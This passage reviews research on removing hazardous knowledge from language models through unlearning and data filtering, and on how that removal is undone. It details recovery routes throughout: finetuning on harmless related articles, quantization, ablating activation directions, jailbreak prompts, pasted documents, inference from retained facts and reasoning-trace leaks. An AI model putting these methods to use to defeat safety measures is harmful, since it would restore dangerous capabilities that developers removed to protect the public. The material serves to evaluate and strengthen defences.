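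Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on questions it was supposed to keep answering correctly fell to 25%, but finetuning still recovered many of the forgotten dates.

The conclusion depends on the facts being independent. The test of this used random birthdays invented for random names. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on some of them after finetuning on the rest, so learning some gave it little help with the others. Independence is less certain for WMDP, since one fact about a virus may help a model guess another.

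In the birthday experiments, recovery also depended on how the model had learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by finetuning and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, which is close to guessing. Finetuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts taught by finetuning, so they may overstate how robustly a method would remove knowledge from pretraining.

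A model can pass the test and still have the knowledge. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some would not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model by training it to hide certain birthdays while still giving others from the same list. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but finetuning quickly raised it to 83%. It is therefore fairly hard to make a model that passes the test while keeping the knowledge.

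### How little it takes to bring knowledge back

Other experiments have looked for the easiest way to recover knowledge. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Eldan and Russinovich had finetuned to forget the Harry Potter books. Its creators had measured its "familiarity" with the books by having GPT-4 judge how it continued passages about them. By this measure, it had lost 77% of the original model's familiarity. The eight tests gave a more mixed picture:

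| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | The forgetting carried over |
| Jailbreaks | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or summaries in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
| Finetuning on about 10% of the books | Familiarity came close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two-option questions |
| Probes of the activations | As accurate as on the original for easy questions |
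| Comparison with a prompt to feign ignorance | Unlearning reduced familiarity more than the prompt did |
| Related subjects | Some loss on English mythology and the making of the films |

The most damaging result is that the model could still answer trivia questions about the books. It had learned to write as though it did not know them, because Eldan and Russinovich had trained it on text that replaced the books' special terms with generic ones. It also scored higher on their measure when it avoided the special terms.

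Recovering knowledge by finetuning on the Harry Potter books is weaker evidence that the model had hidden it, because the excerpts contain some of the answers. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by finetuning on text that did not answer the test questions. In one experiment, they removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the finetuning text. After light unlearning, the model still recovered the name in over 70% of tests, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder.

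They also tested whether finetuning on harmless, general information from public articles on related subjects would restore hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 graded the relevance of the models' answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10, so a high score doesn't mean every detail was correct. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.9. Three unlearning methods reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.7, and finetuning on the articles raised it to between 5.1 and 5.2.

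An experiment with names suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues had a model memorise lists containing "Anthony" followed by "Mark", made it unlearn them, and then finetuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced "Mark" again every time if the pair had occurred seven times in each original list, 23% of the time if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them, so training the model to produce "Anthony" again also brought back "Mark".

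The results varied with the unlearning method and the kind of test. After RMU, finetuning easily restored multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences properly. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data undid both RMU and another method.

Some recoveries need no training. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues blocked certain directions in an unlearned model's activations and raised its WMDP biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. This is a more complete recovery than the 71% that Arditi and Chughtai achieved with RMU.

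Unlearned knowledge can return even when a model is only quantized, which people often do so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method also protected the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After quantization to 4 bits, they retained 83%.

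Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size:

step = largest weight in the block / 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, 4-bit quantization rounds weights to multiples of 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning has moved another weight from 0.312 to 0.318. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning methods make very small updates to avoid damaging the model. A common benchmark uses a peak learning rate of 0.00001, while Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B with 0.0003. After rounding, much of the unlearned model may therefore be identical to the original.

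Recovery after rounding is unusually clear evidence of suppression, because rounding can't add knowledge to a model. It also means someone could undo unlearning by accident. Zhang and colleagues reduced the recovery by applying larger learning rates to only the most relevant parts of the network, but the results depended heavily on the exact settings.

### Tampering as a measure of capability

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, made the most systematic comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B at various strengths, which gave 65 models, and tried to recover the lost biology in 11 ways. Five used only prompts. The other six tampered with the model by changing its activations or weights. The table gives WMDP biology scores for four of the methods:

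| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Each finetuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points. EleutherAI's filtered models still had not matched an unfiltered one after about 10,000 steps.

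TAR, which simulates finetuning attacks during training, was the only method to resist most of them. But it also badly damaged the model's writing, lowering its score on a test of long answers from 0.78 to 0.12. Che and colleagues do not count this as a success, because a model that can barely write is of little use to attackers or other users.

They also found that finetuning was at least as effective as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. This finding also applies to models that users can reach only through a company's service. Testers usually look for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but they can't try every prompt, so a failed search doesn't show that none would work. By finetuning its own model before release, a company could get a cautious estimate of what prompts might one day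 extract.

The estimate can be too low, as it was for five models against the institute's attacks. It could also be far too high for a model that hides its knowledge well from prompts. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, so the pattern may not hold for other base models.

### Attempts at sturdier forgetting

Researchers have since proposed several explanations for why unlearning is so easy to reverse, each with a method that follows from it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, suggest that ordinary unlearning finds a fragile setting of the weights, where a small change is enough to bring the knowledge back. They use sharpness-aware minimisation to look for a flatter region. At each step, the algorithm finds the small change to the weights that would most restore the knowledge, then trains the model to forget despite that change. This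 is roughly the same as minimising:

forget loss + ρ × ‖gradient of the forget loss‖

The second term penalises places where the loss is steep, and ρ sets the size of the change to guard against.

Fan and colleagues added this to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid. They then finetuned Zephyr on texts from the forget set and measured its accuracy on WMDP biology:

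| Texts used in finetuning | NPO | NPO with flat-loss training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 43% | 30% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 60 | 63% | 55% |

Further training on sixty texts was enough to undo most of the forgetting, so this method delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. Both models also scored under 45% on MMLU, compared with about 58% for the original Zephyr.

A different explanation is that unlearning damages general concepts instead of specific facts. A model can become less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France by forgetting that fact, but also by forgetting what a capital is. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) found that making a model unlearn the fact about Paris also made it unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Finetuning on related text that uses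 the general concept can repair it, and the specific fact then returns too. This would also explain why Hu and colleagues' harmless articles worked.

In 50 unlearning runs by Sondej and Yang, finetuning could reverse only the forgetting that happened after the model's loss on text it should still predict well had risen by 0.1%. Most earlier methods let this loss rise much further, then try to bring it back down.

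CIR is designed to avoid the damage. Each update to a layer's weights is a product of the activations entering the layer and the gradients coming back to it. CIR first removes from both the parts common to many texts, so that the update mainly affects what is specific to the fact being forgotten.

In a test on Llama 3.1 8B using Deeb and Roger's split between facts and 100 passes of finetuning, CIR reportedly lowered accuracy after finetuning over 30 times as much as circuit breaking did. Accuracy on the biology questions can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches chance, so circuit breaking must have lowered it by little more than one point. The ratio therefore reflects the weakness of circuit breaking under this test as much as the strength of CIR.

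Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe a similar problem in terms of the directions in which activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and many minor ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions. By their approximation, the share of a change that finetuning reverses is:

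recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

How much of the unlearning change finetuning reverses in a given activation direction depends on cσ²T, where c is a constant, σ² is the variance of activations in that direction, and T is the number of finetuning steps. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, finetuning reverses 95% of the change. After the same number of steps, it reverses only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

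Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested it with the same split between facts, starting from a method that disrupts the outputs of the feed-forward layers. The original model scored 64.0% on biology and 57.6% on cybersecurity. The other models' scores before and after finetuning were:

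| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| With MCU | 29.1% → 57.5% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| With CIR | 22.1% → 29.7% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

Models trained with the combination scored close to chance after finetuning and lost less than one point on MMLU, a much better result than those of the methods Deeb and Roger tested. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU made little difference on its own. Xiao and colleagues also found that flat-loss training helped only inconsistently.

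*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third explanation, that models learn to cancel out knowledge instead of losing it. Suppose one weight pushes a model towards a dangerous answer with a strength of 3, and another has no effect on it. Unlearning could reduce the first to 0, or it could change the second until it pushes back with a strength of 3. The answer disappears either way, but in the second case further finetuning may disturb the opposing weight and let the answer return.

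The unlearning method FDCU estimates each weight's contribution by multiplying its value by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. It then largely prevents unlearning from changing any weight whose contribution is zero or negative, so that the weight can't become a suppressor. It also limits changes to weights that matter for general knowledge.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on refusing harmful requests. With the restriction on suppressors, a small Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 91.0% to 88.6% after retraining, compared with a fall from 90.5% to 81.2% without it. For hazardous knowledge, FDCU was hardly better than CIR, with Llama 3 8B scoring 32.5% on biology after retraining, against 33.4% with CIR. The test was also fairly light, because retraining made only three passes over a fifth of the forget set and changed only a small LoRA addition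 to the weights.

None of these results shows how well the methods would withstand an attacker who has a large collection of relevant papers, the test EleutherAI applied to filtering. CIR and MCU have mainly passed tests of whether a model recovers facts without being given them again. Xiao and colleagues also did not test MCU against jailbreaks or quantization. Quantization may be a particular risk for methods designed to change a model as little as possible, because rounding erases small changes.

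How well a method resists one kind of further training is also a poor guide to how well it resists another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares families of methods and reports that methods that push the model's predictions away from the forgotten text are generally better at resisting relearning on the same subject, while methods that disrupt activations are better at resisting finetuning on unrelated subjects.

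### How much resistance is enough

If an unlearned model relearns a subject no faster than an oracle, a model that was never trained on it, the unlearning has worked as well as it can. But an oracle can also learn the subject, so whether a model that matches it is safe to release depends on how hard the subject is to teach.

The computing needed for finetuning is cheap. Each of EleutherAI's finetuning runs on its filtered models took 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 at $3 an hour. Finetuning a larger model would cost more, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. A safeguard that withstands 1,000 steps instead of 10 costs a hundred times more in computing to break, but that may still be only a few dollars.

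Good data is harder to get. WMDP's 3,668 questions cost over $200,000 to produce, or about $55 each, and they exclude the most dangerous material by design. An attacker would need that material, and few people could write it or tell whether it was correct. A novice might finetune a model on incorrect instructions without noticing.

The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It paid for original, expert-checked exam questions, while an attacker could train on ordinary text, and many relevant biology papers are already public. Unpublished practical knowledge would be the hardest material to find, and WMDP's budget is of little use for estimating what that would cost.

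The best argument for insisting on the oracle standard is that the dangerous data is hard to get. An attacker can recover suppressed knowledge with harmless articles, a handful of known facts or a change in numerical precision, but has to find the dangerous material to restore knowledge that was removed. Although making the attacker run more finetuning steps adds little protection by itself, having to find the data could stop people who have a computer and no expertise.

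Deeb and Roger note that removal may be more than safety requires. If users can only send prompts to a model, hidden knowledge does no harm as long as no prompt can extract it. It is hard to show that no such prompt exists. RMU held up well against many automated attacks, but people later beat it with prompts written by hand. A company that lets customers finetune its models needs a higher standard, because harmless articles like those Hu and colleagues used could pass a screen for dangerous biology.

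Open-weight models need the most resistance to further training, partly because an attacker has to succeed only once. A group that collected the missing data and finetuned the model could publish the result for anyone to download for free. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to consider what the best-equipped group willing to share its work could do, even if an ordinary user could never afford the data.

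## Can the model get the knowledge back from documents or reasoning?

A user may be able to get a model to use knowledge it has lost without finetuning it. Language models can use information that appears only in the prompt (in-context learning), so a user can paste in a paper on the missing subject and ask about it. A model may also work out a missing fact from others that it kept. Neither route changes the weights, so a model could match the oracle in every relearning test and still recover the knowledge in one of these ways.

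*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on unlearning to control what people do with models, because a user can reintroduce the removed knowledge in the prompt. In its example, a model knows that a tiger is a big, striped cat and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what a cat is and still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would lose zebras too.

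The argument applies even to perfect removal, since a model that never saw the material in training can still read a definition in its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, though they expect filters to be limited too. A malicious user may learn even from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. They ran no experiments, so they don't show how much a model can do with what it reads.

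### An open-book exam

EleutherAI tested whether its filtered models could get the knowledge back from documents. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. An expert should know the answers without the abstract, while a non-expert should find the questions hard without it and trivial with it. The models answered the questions both with and without the abstracts.

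Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them do badly, even though the abstract contained the answer. Filtering affects only what a model learns in training, while circuit breaking disrupts its processing whenever the subject comes up, including in a document the user supplies.

No defence withstood finetuning and documents together, probably because finetuning disables circuit breaking, as it did in EleutherAI's other tests, and the abstract then supplies the information that was filtered out.

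The exam tested an easy use of documents, since its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Casper's test was about new work in the field, and the exam doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several papers into a working procedure or notice that one of them was wrong. But a more capable model could do more with the same papers.

Circuit breaking also has a drawback here, because a model that can't use a virology abstract can't explain one to a doctor.

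### Deducing a removed fact

A model could also recover removed knowledge without documents, by reasoning from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model could rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Experiments on this have mostly used facts about people and places, because it is easier to tell which of those facts follow from others.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family network of 100 people. One fact in it is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. A model that forgets this may still know that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. The forgotten fact follows from these two under the test's rules, which ignore the possibility that Wyatt is a stepson. The paper counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the remaining facts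 under any of the 48 rules.

They finetuned four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. For each one, they looked for blocking sets, meaning groups of facts whose removal would prevent every deduction, with none to spare. They scored each method on the blocking set it came closest to removing:

recall = facts removed from the blocking set / facts in the blocking set

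The evaluation also measured how many of the other facts the model kept. None of the four unlearning methods averaged 80% on both measures. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the unwanted fact worse, did best. On Llama 2 7B, it kept 77% of the other facts when it removed at least 80% of the blocking set. The 80% threshold is lenient because a single surviving fact can be enough for a deduction. Removing only the target fact did little damage, but blocking every deduction could require removing more than ten facts.

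In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on two models with seven to eight billion weights, using 200 real facts that each model had already learned. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts and collected those it still affirmed. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated how confidently it could infer the fact targeted for unlearning from those related facts alone.

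One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning made the model too uncertain about this to count as knowing it. But the model was still fairly confident that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Those two facts suggest the unlearned fact without proving it.

Counting such inferences lowered the measured forgetting by at least 20% in most of the 40 settings, and by more than 30% in over half. These percentages exaggerate the effect because many methods had barely removed the facts. For example, on a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 is a 74% drop. In the 12 settings where the direct score was above 0.6, counting inferences lowered it by 2% to 31%.

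In the five settings with the smallest of those falls, unlearning also did heavy damage, changing at least a quarter of the model's answers about neighbouring facts. Only two of the 12 settings left 80% of those answers unchanged. In these two, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.53 and from 0.69 to 0.59, so inference recovered a moderate share of what a careful method had removed.

### Removing the supporting facts too

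A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. A developer could try to remove such supporting facts along with the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books.

Removing every supporting fact is excessive, because a chain of reasoning fails if one link is missing. The method looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every known chain. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts that the model holds weakly. In the Weasley example, the model can break the chain by forgetting that Arthur is Ron's father, and it can still remember that he is Ginny's father.

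The table shows results for one unlearning method, negative preference optimisation with extra training on facts to keep. The first score for each model measures how far unlearning weakened the chains, where 1 means it broke them all. The second is the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same.

| Facts unlearned | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
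|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

The minimum cut was a good compromise for Qwen but a much weaker one for Gemma. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200, perhaps because the search missed more of the chains for the added targets. The score measures whether the supporting facts survive, so it rises almost automatically when a developer unlearns them. It doesn't measure whether the model can still infer the target some other way.

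Family relationships are also an easy case because the chains are short and the rules are clear. To apply this method to weapons, a developer would need to find the many ways ordinary chemistry or biology supports a dangerous conclusion. Students and researchers use much of the knowledge the method would remove.

### Leaks in the model's reasoning

A model may also use a supposedly forgotten fact to work out another answer. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* with six kinds of multi-step question. For example, after a model had unlearned that a man named Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they could ask on which continent he held citizenship. They measured forgetting as the share of its original accuracy the model had lost.

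The results depended heavily on the kind of question. One method cut the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 80% on direct questions, but not at all on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. In other cases, accuracy fell more on multi-step questions. With RMU, Llama 3.1 8B lost 22% of its accuracy on direct questions and 88% on questions that combined two conditions. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the forgotten fact, because it might, for example, have guessed "Europe" from a man's name.

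A model can also reveal what it knows in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. Judging by the final answers, unlearning appeared to have worked. But OpenAI's o3-mini judged that 19.7% of an eight-billion-parameter model's chains of thought still added relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. Neither making the model skip its reasoning nor discouraging words such as "wait" solved the problem.

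Unlearning also damaged general reasoning. Negative preference optimisation reduced a 14-billion-weight model's accuracy to zero on three hard tests of mathematics and science, and RMU lowered it substantially. Wang, Fan and colleagues therefore proposed R²MU, which also scrambles activations on dangerous reasoning steps and trains on worked mathematics problems to protect other reasoning.

A later test found that R²MU has a serious side effect. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used it to make models unlearn facts about fictional authors. On 95% to 100% of prompts about those authors, the models' reasoning became incoherent or repetitive and never reached an answer. That might be acceptable for a question about weapons, but not for a harmless question that happens to trigger the same failure.

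The paper's own method doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence and stops it at the first leak. The model then continues from a learned signal that steers it towards saying it doesn't know. With this method, the models gave coherent refusals to every question about the authors they were meant to forget. Like other controls around a model, it doesn't protect downloaded weights.

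The chains of thought in these leaks probably revealed knowledge that had survived unlearning, since RMU leaves much of the biology in the weights. None of the leaks shows that a model rebuilt lost knowledge by reasoning. To test whether a model can do that, researchers would need a strong reasoning model that had never seen the material.

### What removal still costs a novice

A defender of removal can reply that someone has to have written down the missing knowledge, and the user has to find it and understand it well enough to act on it. An expert can do this without much help, but a novice may not know what to search for or which of two contradictory papers to believe. A model that already knew the subject could help a novice with both.

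Search tools weaken this reply because the model can find the documents itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that filtering may be less effective where harmful information is easy to search for. Stronger reasoning weakens the reply further because a model that can compare and explain papers also does some of the work of understanding them. This is why O'Brien worries about agents.

The reply holds up best for unpublished knowledge, such as the practical tricks that make a laboratory procedure work. Reasoning is also of limited help in biology, because much of the field consists of experimental results that can't be deduced from general principles. With software, an agent can read a program, try an attack and see at once whether it worked, so removal is likely to last longer for laboratory biology than for hacking. But the amount of biology that models can infer can grow. Anthropic's models, for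 example, predicted how genetic changes affect a virus's shell without specific training.

Even a small loss of reliability can matter in a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. A novice who gets each step right 90% of the time with a filtered model succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If an unfiltered model raises the per-step rate to 99%, the chance of success is about 90%. Removing the knowledge would prevent more than half of the successes, but a search tool that restored the missing nine percentage points per step would cancel the whole benefit.

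### Measuring the remaining benefit

A randomised trial with novices could measure how much protection is left. It would need two capable models that differed only in whether their training data had included a harmless but unfamiliar laboratory subject. Novices would plan or carry out a procedure in that subject with one of the models, either with or without a search tool, and experts would grade the results without knowing which model had helped. The share of the benefit that survives search would be:

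remaining share = (unfiltered − filtered, with search) / (unfiltered − filtered, without search)

Suppose novices without search scored 60 with the unfiltered model and 30 with the filtered one, while novices with search scored 70 and 62. Filtering would lower scores by 30 points without search and 8 points with it, so the share of the effect that remains with search would be 8/30, or about 27%.

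Another group should have the search tool but no model, to show whether either model helps at all. The experimenters could also plant errors in some of the documents, since a model that learned the subject in training may be better at catching them. Repeating the trial with a stronger pair of models would show whether the remaining share shrinks as reasoning improves.

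## Can skills and tendencies be removed as facts can?

Filtering left EleutherAI's models with a lasting gap in their knowledge of dangerous biology. Developers have also long filtered out toxic text, such as insults and threats, in the hope of making models write politely, but this has worked less well. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which this filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most fields. The paper's own experiments suggest that a model can end up more polite if its pretraining text included some abuse.

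### Learning about toxicity in order to avoid it

Their argument starts from the finding that finetuning made GPT-2 less abusive but left the mechanisms behind the abuse in place. If later training can't remove what a model knows about toxicity, a developer might do better to make that knowledge clearer, so that the model is easier to steer away from it.

The steering method is called inference-time intervention. Researchers find a direction in the activations that separates toxic text from other text, then push the activations the opposite way while the model writes. The difficulty is that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues measure how entangled a feature is by its largest overlap with any other:

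entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with a direction for medical vocabulary. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also shifts them 8 units along the medical direction, which could make the model worse at medicine. With an overlap of 0.4, the shift along the medical direction would be 4 units.

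The researchers first trained a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Even the best arrangement would have an average entanglement of √(8/44) ≈ 0.43, and the trained model's was around 0.8. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as the researchers added more examples of them.

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained versions of it on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture. Every version was trained on the same amount of clean text, so a shortage of clean text can't explain differences between them.

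Before steering, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose. They also became steadily better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan data improved their general ability. With steering, the models wrote less toxic text as the share rose, up to a point, after which toxicity increased again. Combining 4chan data with steering also gave a better balance between politeness and general ability than finetuning did.

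Probes gave some support to the proposed explanation. On 8,960 texts that people had labelled toxic or harmless, the probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the model trained on none. The difference is small, but the steering used only the 30 attention heads where probes were most accurate, and the 4chan model had more heads with high accuracy.

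This approach could help a company that runs its own model. But anyone who downloaded the model could leave out the steering, just as they could leave out clamping, and would then have a more toxic model than if the developer had trained it only on clean text.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also keeps harmful subjects in the training data, but changes how the text presents them. One of its prompts has a language model rewrite a harmful text as a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. They discuss all the original ideas, but the parent rephrases anything harmful and immediately explains why it is sensitive. Each line must be safe even out of context. The resulting training data still covers hatred or cruelty, but includes reasons not to imitate it.

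Both approaches are based on the assumption that a model must learn about harm to avoid it. This kind of rewriting would be a poor safeguard for a weapon recipe, because if the parent and child discussed every idea in the original, the new text could still contain the recipe in gentler language.

### Why toxicity might differ from virology

EleutherAI suggested that both sets of results could be right. It hypothesized that models need exposure to harmful material to avoid developing bad tendencies, such as toxicity, but not to avoid acquiring precise knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure.

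There is good reason to expect tendencies to be harder to remove than facts. A laboratory procedure contains details that a model can't guess, so someone has to supply them. An insult needs only ordinary words and an idea of what hurts people, both of which a model can learn from novels. Turning a polite model into an abusive one may take very little new information. Finetuning on ten examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

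This also makes the oracle a less useful standard for tendencies. Suppose a model pretrained without any abusive text becomes abusive after ten examples. An unlearned model that also needs ten examples meets the definition of removal, but it is hardly any safer to download.

Skills and tendencies are not always clearly separate from facts. Toxicity, for example, involves some facts, because a model that has never seen a particular slur is unlikely to produce it. Filtering the slur out of the training data might still leave the model able to express contempt in other words.

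The hypothesis also rests on comparing very different experiments. EleutherAI measured what models could answer after retraining, while Li, Chen and colleagues measured how models wrote after steering. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers could pretrain three models, filtering out facts for one and a tendency for another within the same subject. The first might train on text without the facts about a group of harmless drugs. The second might train on text that keeps those facts but omits every example of reckless medical advice, with the same number of tokens removed. The third would train on all the text.

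The experimenters would then finetune the models on 50 facts about the drugs and test them on other facts. Separately, they would finetune them on 50 reckless answers and test them on questions about other medicines. If EleutherAI is right, the model filtered of facts should stay ignorant of those it wasn't shown, while the model filtered of reckless advice should quickly become as reckless as the unfiltered one. The model filtered of reckless advice might also be worse at spotting such advice from others. If the two filtered models were equally slow to catch up with the unfiltered one, the distinction would be much less useful.

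### Filtering a hacking skill

It is less clear whether skills can be removed as facts can. The arithmetic oracle, which was trained without multiplication and division, was slow to learn them later, so leaving a skill out of training can work. But nothing else that model learned gave it much practice at multiplying. Ordinary programming exercises many of the abilities used in hacking, so leaving hacking out of training may be less effective.

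Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, is a large-scale example. It has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as EleutherAI's models. According to Moonshot's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training, though nobody had deliberately taught it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. (Mid-training comes between pretraining and finetuning, and usually uses more carefully chosen text.) Before releasing the weights, the company removed security-related data from both stages and kept general programming tasks.

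Moonshot compared the result with a similar version trained without these cuts. Antipov (2026) reports in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* that Moonshot's internal test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has up to three attempts to get the program to run arbitrary code inside an isolated environment.

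Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports the scores for the two versions, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
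| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The unfiltered model scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. Filtering lowered the released model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but it still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

Even the 9.5-point drop is uncertain. All four scores are multiples of 1/21 (7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21), which suggests that the test had 21 tasks or a small multiple of that. If it had 21, filtering lowered the score by two tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce.

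Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to eliminate the skill. It argued that organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own software. A modest reduction could be enough to meet Moonshot's goal, but it is much less than Casper's idea of a model that lacks a dangerous ability altogether.

### Why the skill came back

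General programming practice probably supplied much of what the filter removed. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can fail, run an experiment and revise its plan when the experiment goes wrong. An agent that repairs ordinary bugs does nearly the same things. Reinforcement learning on bug repair can therefore strengthen the abilities an attack needs, even if no training task mentions security.

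The model's other scores fit this explanation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports tests by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 13% with K3 to 67% with K3.1 Pro. An agent that improves this much at long programming tasks should also improve at long hacking tasks, unless it lacks specific knowledge they require.

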